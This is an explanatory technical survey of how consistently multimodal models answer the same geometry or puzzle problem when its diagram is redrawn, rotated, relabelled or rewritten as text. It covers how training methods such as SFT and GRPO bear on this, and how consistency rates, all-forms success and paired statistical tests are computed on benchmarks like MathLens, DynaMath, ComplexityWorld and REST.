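# Consistency of multimodal models across different renderings of the same problem, and the effect of training method

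## What counts as the same problem, and how these models are trained

A vision-language model, or multimodal model, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to solve math problems that include a diagram, and the same problem can have many different diagrams, or renderings. A model is consistent across renderings if it gives the same answer for all of them, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers often measure this with a consistency rate. They pair up renderings of the same problem and calculate the share of pairs for which the model's two answers agree.

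*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical problem. Triangle ABC has a right angle at C, and the line CD meets side AB at a right angle, dividing it into AD = 24 and DB = 14. The task is to find the length of CD. In a right triangle, this length is the geometric mean of the two pieces, so CD = √(24 × 14) = √336 = 4√21, or about 18.3.

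The problem can appear as the original textbook diagram. A program can also redraw the diagram from a list of its facts, rotate it, or relabel its corners, in which case the question must use the new letters too. Someone can also write the facts as sentences and leave out the picture. The length the problem asks for, CD in the original, is 4√21 in every version. A model that takes 24 to be the length of AC in only one version will give a different answer there. Does a model's answer stay the same across these versions, and does its training method affect this?

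### From picture to answer

Six of the seven families of smaller models that Chung and colleagues compare start from Qwen2.5-VL. The model consists of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*).

The software first resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. In 28 of the encoder's 32 layers, each square exchanges information only with others in the same window of at most 8 by 8 squares. The connecting network then joins each block of four neighbouring vectors and maps it to a single vector of the length the language model uses for a token, its unit of text (a word or a piece of one). A diagram of 560 by 420 pixels gives 1,200 squares and 300 visual tokens, each with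 a row number and a column number. The language model then processes the visual tokens like any other tokens in its input, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The successor model has the same three-part design (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

Turning the triangle by 90 degrees moves the "24" to a different block, with different row and column numbers. The lines cross the squares at different angles, different squares share a window, and the tokens reach the language model in a different order. Relabeling the corners with new letters leaves the lines in place but changes the tokens that cover the corners and the words of the question. In both cases the language model computes its answer from a different input, and nothing in the design forces that answer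 to match the original one.

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) make this argument for rotation, scale and viewpoint in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*. They contrast vision-language models with convolutional networks, an older type of image model in which shifting the picture shifts the network's internal features to match. A vision-language model has to learn its stability from data, and it may well learn a good deal of it even without a guarantee.

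### Four kinds of change

Chung and colleagues give "the same problem" a formal meaning. They start from FormalGeo-7K, a collection of geometry problems with symbolic annotations, and treat each problem as a set of facts S (AD = 24, CD perpendicular to AB) together with a task φ (compute CD). The answer is a function of the two, A = f(φ, S). A change τ preserves the answer if

$$f(\varphi, S) = f(\varphi, \tau(S)).$$

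The equation alone is a little loose, because swapping the 24 and the 14 would also satisfy it even though that changes the facts. The definition therefore depends partly on which changes are permitted. It does not depend on appearance. In one of their sample diagrams, the researchers deliberately draw an obtuse angle as an acute one so that nobody can estimate the answer by eye. They also delete from the question every fact that the diagram already shows, which is why the triangle problem asks for CD and gives no numbers. Otherwise, a model could ignore the diagram and still be perfectly consistent.

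Pixel-level changes, such as blur, noise or lower resolution, alter the stored image. The problem stays the same only while the labels are legible; if the "24" is too blurred to read, nobody can solve the problem. Chung and colleagues consider such changes insufficient for testing, because a model's answer often shifts in response to the picture's abnormal look, even though the meaning hasn't changed.

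Structural changes alter the specification, and a program then draws a new, clean diagram. Chung and colleagues make six of these for each problem:

- one to three random triangles or quadrilaterals added to the drawing
- one to three extra lines between existing points
- a mirror image, with the letters still readable
- a rotation, with the letters still upright
- a second, unrelated diagram placed next to the first, with the labels revised
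- a new set of letters

Each problem has eight pictures, including the original diagram and a plain redrawn one. The team checks the drawings by hand and discards a problem if any version is unusable, which leaves 926 problems.

For a question about a length or an angle, all six changes leave the problem exactly the same. But a rotation can change the answer to "Which point lies to the left of D?", and a mirror image reverses clockwise and anticlockwise. Zou and colleagues rotate pictures for training, so they remove questions containing words such as left, right, top, bottom or clockwise, and keep about 7,000 of 8,082. Their filter checks only the wording of the question, so it would miss cases where only the picture depends on orientation, such as a 6 that turns into a 9. Changing the letters causes a smaller difficulty, which is that an answer that names an angle has to be translated before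 it can be compared.

A change of notation replaces one system of signs with another. For example, a map, a graph (dots joined by numbered lines) and a table of distances can all represent the same towns and roads. The shortest route between two towns is the same in all three if they contain the same distances. But the map also shows which town is farthest north, and the table does not. Whether two notations state the same problem therefore depends on the question, and someone has to check that each notation contains every fact needed to answer it.

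A change of medium replaces the image with text. Chung and colleagues use fixed templates to generate their text from the same facts as the diagram. For example, the entry for equal lengths becomes "Segment AB is equal in length to segment CD". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build similar pairs in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*. One of their tasks asks for the total area of several shapes, given either as a description or as a drawing with labelled dimensions.

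A text version and a picture version are strictly the same problem only if the text is complete, and often it isn't. Chung and colleagues reproduce a text-only item from MathVerse, a widely used set of visual mathematics problems, in which a line crosses two parallel lines, angle 1 is 50 degrees, and the question is the size of angle 2. Without the picture, the answer could be 50 or 130 degrees, and both are among the choices. Complete text also makes the task easier in one respect, because it specifies which segment has length 24, while a model given a diagram must work that out. A model that answers the text and picture versions differently may therefore simply have failed to read the picture, but that wouldn't explain different answers to two equally clear pictures.

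### Supervised fine-tuning

The model before the additional training under study is the backbone, and a saved version from any stage of training is a checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a backbone's training on worked solutions. Li and colleagues define its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as a sum with one term for each token of the solution:

$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big].$$

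Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the worked solution, and θ is the model's adjustable numbers. At each position, the model has the problem and the solution so far, and the loss is higher the less probability it gives to the example's next token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, 0.5 adds about 0.7, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to make the example more probable.

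This loss gives no credit to a correct solution that takes a different path, because the target is one particular text. It also has no term that compares two renderings. If the training set contains only one drawing of the triangle, the model can reduce the loss equally well by associating the solution with that drawing's appearance or by learning to read the labels.

In multimodal SFT, the problem x includes an image. In textual SFT, x contains only text, so the vision encoder has no input and receives no gradient from the loss, and all the learning happens in the language model.

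### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) for these models needs only the final answer to each problem. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks their final answers, and training makes the solutions that pass more probable. *HopChain* (2026) defines the reward for image problems in the usual way, as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. *Vero* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the two strings match when capitalization and spaces are ignored, or if a mathematical comparison succeeds. An answer of √336 should pass the second test if the reference is 4√21. This approach is commonly called RL with verifiable rewards, a name that *ASTERISM* (2026) traces to Tülu 3, a project on training language models.

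Most of the work on vision-language models uses a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text (with a learned model for scoring the answers, where later work mostly uses a rule). For each question the model samples a group of answers. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

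Suppose the model answers the triangle problem four times from one picture and the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1, −1. Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage, including the correct steps in a failed solution. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, and a limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities removes the incentive for large changes. The original version also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both omit this penalty.

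The size of the advantages depends on how mixed the group is. With three right answers and one wrong, the right ones get about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because questions that the model almost always or almost never solves have a low standard deviation and so produce larger advantages. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

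Ordinary GRPO doesn't directly reward consistency, because each group contains answers to only one picture. If all four answers to the textbook diagram are right, they give no training signal, even if the model would fail on a rotated copy. Adding the rotated copy to the training data creates a separate group, and the formula never compares the two groups. Any gain in agreement therefore has to come indirectly, for example because the model gets better at reading diagrams in general. Some newer methods do link the rewards for two views.

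### The training routes

Developers combine these methods in different orders, and the comparisons of released models depend on the order. Chung and colleagues group the models as follows.

| Route | Training after the backbone | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | RL on problems with images | VL-Rethinker, R1-ShareVL |
| Multimodal SFT, then RL | Worked solutions to image problems, then RL on problems with images | Vision-R1, R1-Onevision |
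| Textual SFT, then RL | Worked solutions to text-only problems, then RL on problems with images | Revisual-R1, Open-Vision-Reasoner |

Revisual-R1 fits its row only roughly, since its makers also ran a stage of RL on text.

One reason for putting SFT before RL is that the GRPO formula gives no training signal when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. Li and colleagues mention this shortage of positive rewards among the known difficulties of RL on image problems. A model already trained on worked solutions is more likely to answer hard problems correctly some of the time. Li and colleagues also expect starting with SFT to make the early phase of RL faster and more stable.

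All six models in the table start from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL, which has about seven billion parameters, but each team chose its own training problems and worked solutions. A difference in results between two training methods may therefore come from the data as much as from the methods.

Comparing the finished Vision-R1 with its backbone measures the combined effect of SFT and RL. Only a comparison with Vision-R1's own SFT checkpoint isolates the effect of RL. The developers of all four models with an SFT stage have released that checkpoint. The seventh family, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, falls outside the three training routes because its developers have not disclosed the training data, and Chung and colleagues can only compare it with its base model.

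## How consistency across renderings is tested

### Building the diagrams

Chung and colleagues call their set of 926 geometry problems MathLens. They first published it in October 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. Each problem starts as a list of predicates, which are facts in a fixed notation such as Collinear(AB, BC) or EqualLength(AB, CD). A program turns every predicate into an equation about the coordinates of the points. In the triangle problem, CD is perpendicular to AB, and the matching equation is

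$$(x_C-x_D)(x_A-x_B)+(y_C-y_D)(y_A-y_B)=0.$$

The right angle at C gives another equation of this kind, as does the fact that D lies on AB. One drawing that satisfies all the equations has D at (0, 0), A at (−24, 0), B at (14, 0) and C at (0, 18.33). For the right angle at C, the two products are −24 × 14 = −336 and 18.33 × 18.33 = 336, which add up to zero. If C were at (0, 10), they would add up to −236, and the angle would not be a right angle.

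The program solves these equations numerically. It places the points at random, then moves them to shrink the error in the equations using sequential least-squares programming, a routine from the SciPy library. The routine can get stuck on a placement that still breaks a constraint, so the program tries up to ten random starts and drops the problem if they all fail. If one succeeds, a plotting library draws the points, segments, arcs and labels.

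Even when a placement satisfies every equation, two corners may coincide, a line may hide a label, or the triangle may be a thin sliver. The researchers catch these bad drawings by hand. They drop a problem if any of its drawings is bad, so the rotated diagrams cover the same problems as the other versions, and a lower score on them can't come from a harder set of problems. This rule probably also removes some of the most crowded figures, which are harder to redraw cleanly.

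Seven of the eight pictures, all except the original, come from the same drawing program and so share a look. This is an advantage over testing with blur or noise, because a rotated diagram is as sharp as the unrotated one and looks no more unusual. However, MathLens doesn't measure how well models cope with blur, which matters to someone who photographs a worksheet in bad light.

Some structural changes are also milder than others. Extra lines give the model more to sort through, and a second diagram beside the first requires it to find the right one. A drop in accuracy after either change may simply mean that the picture got harder.

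Each problem has a text version and about seven perception probes, which are two-choice questions about single facts in the diagram, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees. Researchers use the probes to check whether a model that fails on a diagram can at least read it. Creating these materials requires a formal specification of the facts in each problem. Chung and colleagues also collected 107 problems from outside geometry, but these lack such a specification, so a program can't redraw them.

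To check whether MathLens measures the same skill as established benchmarks, Chung and colleagues ranked eight models on it and on three visual mathematics benchmarks. The rank correlation for the redrawn diagrams was 0.86 with MathVerse, 0.83 with MathVista and 0.67 with MathVision. With the original diagrams, the correlation with MathVision rose to 0.81, and the researchers suggest that familiarity with published diagram styles may help models on MathVision. Eight models are too few to support this, because the whole difference comes from one model, R1-Onevision, which ranks fifth with the original diagrams and last with the redrawn ones. The other seven models rank in the same order on both versions, so their correlation with MathVision is 0.82 either way.

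### The consistency rate

The rate is an average over problems and, within each problem, over pairs of its diagrams:

$$CR=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbf{1}\big[M(Q,C_i)=M(Q,C_j)\big]\Big].$$

Here M(Q, Cᵢ) is the model's answer to question Q with diagram Cᵢ, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a problem asks for an angle, and the model's answers to the eight diagrams are 65, 65, 65, 50, 65, 115, 65 and 50 degrees. Eight answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The five 65s give 10 matching pairs, the two 50s give one, and the single 115 gives none. The answers match in 11 of the 28 pairs, or 39.3%. If 65 is right, the model's accuracy on this problem is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

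A single wrong answer lowers the share of matching pairs more than it lowers accuracy. With seven right answers and one wrong, accuracy is 87.5%, but only 21 of the 28 pairs match, or 75%. The rate also depends on whether the wrong answers match each other. If the 115 in the example had been a third 50, the rate would have been 46.4% with the same accuracy.

The formula is ambiguous about whether i and j can be the same diagram. If they can, every diagram matches itself, and the score in the example rises from 39.3% to 46.9% (30 out of 64). The measure comes from Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, who use only distinct pairs. They applied it to text, using 490 questions with ten paraphrases each, and had GPT-4 judge whether two answers agreed. They also define a maximum consistency rate, the share of answers in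 the largest matching group. In the example this is 62.5%, regardless of which answer is correct.

### How accuracy affects the rate

Correctness appears nowhere in the formula, but the rate still depends heavily on accuracy, because all right answers to a problem coincide while wrong answers can differ from each other in many ways. The simplest case is a model whose wrong answers never coincide. Two of its answers match only if both are right. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem from any one picture, and its successes on different pictures of that problem are independent, then

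$$CR=\mathbb{E}[p^2]=(\text{mean of }p)^2+\text{variance of }p.$$

Let p be the probability that a model answers a rendering of a given problem correctly. The mean of p across problems is the model's accuracy, and the variance measures how much its successes are concentrated on particular problems. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different consistency rates, and a model that is always wrong can be perfectly consistent.

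| Model | Accuracy | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 30% of problems in every picture; wrong answers never coincide | 30% | 30% |
| Solves every picture with independent probability 0.3; wrong answers never coincide | 30% | 9% |
| Repeats one wrong answer to each problem | 0% | 100% |

If accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, the rate in the first row rises to 40% and the rate in the second row to 16%, but the model is no better in either case at treating two pictures as the same problem. MathLens found that agreement rose after RL, but accuracy rose too, so the higher agreement may not show that the model became more consistent.

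In practice, wrong answers often coincide. When Chung and colleagues gave the triangle problem to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model took 24 as the length of AC and 14 as the length of AB, and answered 2√119. A model that misread all eight diagrams this way would have a consistency rate of 100%. Multiple-choice questions add agreement by chance, since two random guesses among four options match a quarter of the time. MathLens uses open-ended questions, which removes most of the chance agreement but not the agreement caused by repeated misreading.

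Recording which answers are right makes it easy to separate the two kinds of agreement. In the angle example, 10 of the 28 pairs agree on the right answer and one pair agrees on a wrong one. A training method that increased agreement on wrong answers would raise the consistency rate without making the model more useful.

### Success in every rendering

All-forms success is the share of problems that a model solves in every rendering. A model gets no credit for giving the same wrong answer in every rendering, and the angle problem above counts as a failure because the model solved only five of its eight pictures.

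A model's accuracy on each form limits the share of problems it can solve in all forms. If it solves 90% of problems in one form, 80% in another and 70% in a third, it can't solve more than 70% in all three. Its failures affect at most 10 + 20 + 30 = 60% of the problems, so it must solve at least 40% in all three. If success in one form were independent of success in the others, we would expect it to solve 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% in all three. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) reports all-forms success for visual planning puzzles in three forms. One model scores 41.7%, compared with 32.3% expected under independence and a maximum of 56.7% set by its accuracy on its weakest form.

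Differences in difficulty between problems can raise the score above the product even if the model doesn't recognize the same problem in different forms. Suppose half the problems are trivial in every form and the other half are impossible in every form. The model then scores 50% in each of three forms and 50% in all three together, while the product is only 12.5%. A score close to the ceiling is more informative, because it means that the model solves nearly every problem it solves in its worst form in the other forms too.

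The share of problems a model solves in every rendering also depends on the number of renderings. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each one would solve 72.9% of problems in all renderings if there are three, 43.0% if there are eight and 34.9% if there are ten. These scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of renderings. The consistency rate avoids this problem because it averages over pairs of renderings.

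All-forms success also suits problems with several right answers better than a consistency rate does. For example, two different colourings of a map may both give neighbouring regions different colours, but a consistency rate would count them as a disagreement. Pan and colleagues check answers with a program that accepts any valid solution, so both colourings count as successes.

### Variants with different answers: DynaMath

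In 2024, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMath*, used the same calculation under the name worst-case accuracy. They wrote 501 seed questions as Python programs and generated ten variants of each, or 5,010 questions in total. For N seed questions,

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(i,j)\text{ is correct}\big].$$

A question's minimum score is 1 only if the model solves all ten variants. The best of the 14 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 64.8% over all the questions but had a worst-case accuracy of 35.3%. Those models are long out of date, but the test design is still a useful contrast to MathLens.

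Most of DynaMath's seven types of variant can change the correct answer. Six generally make a new problem by changing the numerical values, the dimensions or angles, the type of function, the mathematical operation, the graph structure, or the calendar or timetable. The seventh changes colours, which comes closest to a new rendering of the same problem. It can still change the answer, as in a question that asks what kind of curve the green curve is. Each of the 501 programs therefore recomputes the correct answer for every variant. In 31 programs, the picture stays fixed and only the text varies.

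A low worst-case accuracy on DynaMath shows that a model can't carry a method over to every new instance. The cause may have nothing to do with the picture. Calculation mistakes made up 18.9% of the errors that Zou, Guo and colleagues analysed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they suspect that random numbers are harder to work with than textbook numbers chosen to give neat answers. Twenty students averaged 77.3% on two variants per seed question, but there is no worst-case figure for them, so it is unclear how people would do by this measure.

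A consistency rate on DynaMath would be misleading, because the right answers differ between variants and a model that repeats an answer can be wrong. One seed question asks for the period of a sine curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered 2π, including for curves with a period of π or 4π. Another question shows the graph of |x − a| and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. GPT-4o kept placing the sharp corner at 0 after the graph had moved sideways, and failed seven of eight further variants with a shifted graph.

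Changing a problem's numbers protects against memorized answers. MathLens keeps the numbers the same and takes its problems from existing collections, so a model that has memorized the answer "4√21" from a textbook could give it for every redrawing. The model's consistency would then be weak evidence of how it reads diagrams.

### Repeated runs on the same picture

A model that samples its answers can answer the same picture differently on different runs. Suppose it answers 65 with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2. Two runs on the same picture then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the consistency rate would be 68% even if changing the picture had no effect. If rotating the diagram reverses the two probabilities, the answers to the original and rotated pictures agree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Sampling accounts for the drop from 100% to 68%, and the rotation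 accounts for the further drop to 32%. Repeated runs on the identical picture are needed to separate the two effects.

Zou, Guo and colleagues controlled for sampling noise by collecting five responses to each of 501 questions and comparing them with the first response. Agreement was 92.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 94.1% for GPT-4o, 98.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 99.0% for InternVL2-76B. They had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers from commercial models. They also counted the seed questions for which a model solved some variants and failed others, while giving the same answer to each variant on every repetition. These made up from 18.4% of the seed questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain them.

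Chung and colleagues mostly use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Some models, such as Vision-R1, fall into endless repetition under this setting, so the researchers sample from those at a temperature of 0.6. Vision-R1's consistency rate may therefore include sampling noise that the greedy models' rates don't, which could make the model look less consistent than it is.

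Greedy decoding mostly hides noise rather than removing it. If two answers are almost equally probable, the model gives the same one every time it sees the identical picture, but a shift of a few pixels may change its answer. MathLens has only one plain redrawing per problem. A second, made with a new random seed, would help measure this noise by showing how often answers change when nothing has been deliberately rotated, relabelled or added.

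### Uncertainty from the choice of problems

A different set of problems would also have given a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise and the variation between runs on the same question prediction noise. The law of total variance adds the two:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\text{score}\mid\text{question})\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{question}]\big)}_{\text{data noise}}.$$

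More runs reduce the uncertainty from prediction noise but not from data noise. A paired comparison can reduce the data noise because it uses the difference between two models, or two pictures, on the same question, so the difficulty common to both cancels out.

Chung and colleagues use a paired bootstrap over problems. They draw 926 problems at random from the full set of 926, with repeats allowed. Each draw takes a whole problem, together with the model's answers to it from before and after training. They then calculate how much accuracy differs between the two sets of answers. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the differences gives a confidence interval.

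Resampling whole problems matters even more for consistency, because the 28 pairs of diagrams from one problem share the same eight answers. The 926 problems yield 926 × 28 = 25,928 pairs. Wrongly treating them as independent would give a consistency rate of 40% a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. With problems as the unit, the margin can be as large as about 3 points. Chung and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for the changes in accuracy and perception, but not for the consistency rates. Differences of a point or two between those rates could easily come from the choice of problems.

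### Testing one form against another

Researchers often use McNemar's exact test to compare a model's right-or-wrong results on two forms of the same problems. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, describes the test. It discards items that the model gets right in both forms or wrong in both, leaving b items that it gets right only in the first form and c items that it gets right only in the second. If neither form has an advantage, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

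Suppose a model is given 100 problems, each both as drawn and rotated. It solves 50 both ways, fails 40 both ways, and solves nine only as drawn and one only when rotated, so its accuracy is 59% as drawn and 51% rotated. If rotation had no effect, each of the ten problems solved only one way would be equally likely to fall on either side. A split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would then occur in 22 of 1,024 cases, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. An ordinary test that treated the two sets of 100 results as unrelated would give about 0.26.

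This test compares accuracy, so it can miss inconsistency completely. If, out of 100 problems, a model solves 20 only as drawn and 20 others only when rotated, the two accuracies are equal and the p-value is 1, even though the outcome differs on 40 problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which compares models with optimized versions of themselves, separates how often scores change from the direction of the change. The flip probability is the share of questions on which the two scores differ, here 40%. The degradation probability is the share of those flips that go from right to wrong, here 50%. A study of consistency needs the flip probability, along with repeated runs to establish how many flips would occur even if the rendering stayed the same.

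Each pair of forms needs its own test, so three forms require three tests and eight require 28. If the forms made no difference, one or two of those 28 tests would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Pan and colleagues use the exact McNemar test with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. The p-value of 0.02 from the example would not be significant after a correction for 28 tests. Pan and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of matching pictures, for the same reason that Chung and colleagues resample whole problems.

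### Checking the pictures and the data split

All of these measures assume that the answer is the same in every rendering. Drawing all the versions from one list of facts mostly ensures this, but the program can still leave out a label or hide a line. Pan and colleagues run automated tests that reject images that are blank, are missing objects, don't match their description, or contain visible text that gives away the answer. They also reinspect a sample of images from tasks with low success rates to check that unreadable images didn't cause the failures.

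The program that marks the answers also needs checking. Pan and colleagues gave theirs 113 known solutions, and it accepted them all. They then tested it on 596 altered answers. It rejected all 301 with a broken format or an invalid name, and 288 of the 295 with a changed decision. The other seven turned out to be valid alternatives. However, the researchers point out that the generator and the marking program share code, so an error in the shared part could go unnoticed in both. Checking by hand, as in MathLens, catches different mistakes, mainly visual ones.

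As a final control, researchers who train models before testing them have to keep all renderings of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the upright triangle is in the training set and the rotated one is in the test set, a model can recognize the numbers 24 and 14 and recall 4√21. Accuracy and consistency would both go up, but neither gain would carry over to a new problem. Pan and colleagues recommend this rule for any training with their generators. They also suggest keeping entire visual styles out of training, because a model that has practised on every style in the test may still fail on one it has never seen.

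The same rule applies when the medium changes. For example, *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) presents the same content as an image, as text and as a mixture of the two. A model trained on the text version of a test item would have an advantage on all three. Outsiders often can't check the split between training and test problems for released models, because they would need the complete list of training problems.

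## How consistent current models are

Current models still solve many problems in one form but fail them in another. ComplexityWorld (Pan et al., August 2026) is a benchmark of visual planning puzzles, such as colouring a map, placing cameras or routing robots. It tests consistency directly, because a program keeps the problem fixed while the picture changes completely.

Each puzzle starts as a specification that the model never sees. It lists the objects, their relations and the rules for a solution. A solver finds one solution, which proves that the puzzle is solvable. A renderer then chooses names, icons and a layout and draws the picture. The model receives the picture, a written instruction and the format for its answer. A verifier program with access to the specification checks the answer against every rule.

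Suppose a map-colouring puzzle has four regions, P, Q, R and S, and five shared borders: PQ, PR, QR, QS and RS. The task is to give each region one of three colours so that no neighbours match. One valid answer is P red, Q blue, R green and S red. A model that misses the border between Q and S may colour both blue. The verifier then rejects the whole answer, even though the other four borders are fine, so these scores are very sensitive to small reading errors.

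### One problem in three forms

Pan and colleagues drew 60 puzzle problems, ten from each of six kinds of puzzle, in three forms. For map colouring, form A is a map of territories, form B is a graph with a line between each pair of neighbours, and form C is a table that marks which pairs are neighbours. To tell that two territories are neighbours, the model has to spot a shared border in A, follow a line in B or look up an entry in C. Form C is a table of relations for five of the six kinds of puzzle and a graph of permitted moves for the sixth.

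The table gives the percentage of the 60 problems solved. The last two columns are calculated from the first three, as described in the earlier discussion of all-forms success.

| System | A | B | C | All three | If independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 56.7 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 56.7 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 38.3 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
| Codex agent | 96.7 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 95.0 |

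Both models score above the level expected if their results on the three forms were independent, but a mix of easy and hard problems could explain that. Their distance from the ceiling, the number of problems solved in the weakest form, is more informative. MiMo-v2.5 solved 20 problems in its weakest form, B, but only nine of those in all three forms. Qwen3.7-Plus solved 34 in its weakest form, A, and 25 of those in all three.

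Qwen3.7-Plus also solved many problems in only one of forms A and B, despite similar scores on the two. It solved 34 problems as A and 36 as B. It failed only three as C, so it must have solved between 25 and 28 problems in both A and B. It therefore solved 14 to 20 problems, or up to a third of the set, in exactly one of these two forms. Some of this difference may be sampling noise, because the scores are based on a single answer per picture.

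The Codex agent runs GPT-5.6-Sol in several steps and lets it write files and use tools. Of the 60 problems, it failed two in form A, three in form B and none in form C. It failed no problem in more than one form, so the failures came from the particular picture or from chance. Pan and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.6-Sol without the agent in this study, so we can't tell how consistent the model is by itself. On the benchmark's main set of 390 puzzles, the agent raised the model's score from 75.6% to 83.1%.

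Qwen3.7-Plus and MiMo-v2.5 did better on form C than on either other form, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The layout, icons, wording and labels all changed together, so these results don't establish that tables are easier to read than maps. Pan and colleagues say that their study measures sensitivity to presentation without isolating the effect of any one design choice. Part of the 38.3-point gap between A and C for Qwen3.7-Plus could come from an unfamiliar icon or a confusing name.

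### Replacing the picture with a record

In a separate test on 234 puzzles, Pan and colleagues replaced the picture with a structured record, a text file that lists the same objects, relations and constraints. They kept the instruction, answer format and verifier the same. Qwen3.7-Plus gained 40.6 points to reach 78.2%, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained 21.4 points to reach 93.6%. Qwen3.7-Plus solved none of the puzzles when it got neither the picture nor the record, so the instruction and answer format didn't reveal the solutions.

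The 21.4-point gain means that for at least 21.4% of the puzzles, GPT-5.6-Sol's success depended on whether it was given the picture or the written record. The true share may be higher, because puzzles it solved only from the picture would cancel out some of those it solved only from the record. It still failed 15 puzzles with the record, because planning was hard even with all the facts written out. Most of these were of three kinds, one of which involves fitting falling blocks together.

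The record also replaces the image with text and, at the same time, sorts the facts into a list that the model would otherwise have to compile itself. A person would probably find the list easier too. The picture and the text need to organize the facts in the same way to measure the effect of the medium alone.

### The same words as text and as an image

REST, a benchmark by van Sprang and colleagues (December 2025), comes close to this because its images contain only the words of the question. A model gets each question as text, as an image of the text, and in a mixed form with part as text and part as an image. The questions come from three established text benchmarks and from SoEBench, a new set of 150 puzzles with systems of equations. In a typical puzzle, the model must find 3B − A + 2C from clues such as 2A + B = 15. The researchers generated these puzzles themselves, so no model could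 have seen them in training.

Their consistency score, the render-equivalence rate, is the share of N questions that receive the same answer in all three forms:

$$RER=\frac{\big|\{q: f(q_{\text{text}})=f(q_{\text{image}})=f(q_{\text{mixed}})\}\big|}{N}.$$

The render-equivalence rate is stricter than the pairwise consistency rate. If a model answers 28, 28 and 31 to three renderings of a question, the question counts as 0 in the render-equivalence rate but as one third in the pairwise rate, because one of its three pairs matches. A model with a render-equivalence rate of 64.6% would therefore have a pairwise rate between 64.6% and 76.4%.

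This score counts agreement on wrong answers, so van Sprang and colleagues also report a failure rate, which is the share of questions solved in at least one form that the model fails in at least one other. The table shows both figures for eight of the 15 models, along with the consistency score on REST+, a harder version with more varied images. All figures are percentages and cover only questions whose text the model transcribed correctly.

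| Model | REST consistency | REST failure rate | REST+ consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 5.8 |

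These models are no longer the strongest available. Van Sprang and colleagues also ran the commercial reasoning models with little or no thinking: GPT-5-mini at minimal effort, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with thinking switched off. More thinking might have raised their scores. Using a larger model doesn't seem to be enough, since inconsistency fell only marginally when they tested open models with 72 and 78 billion parameters.

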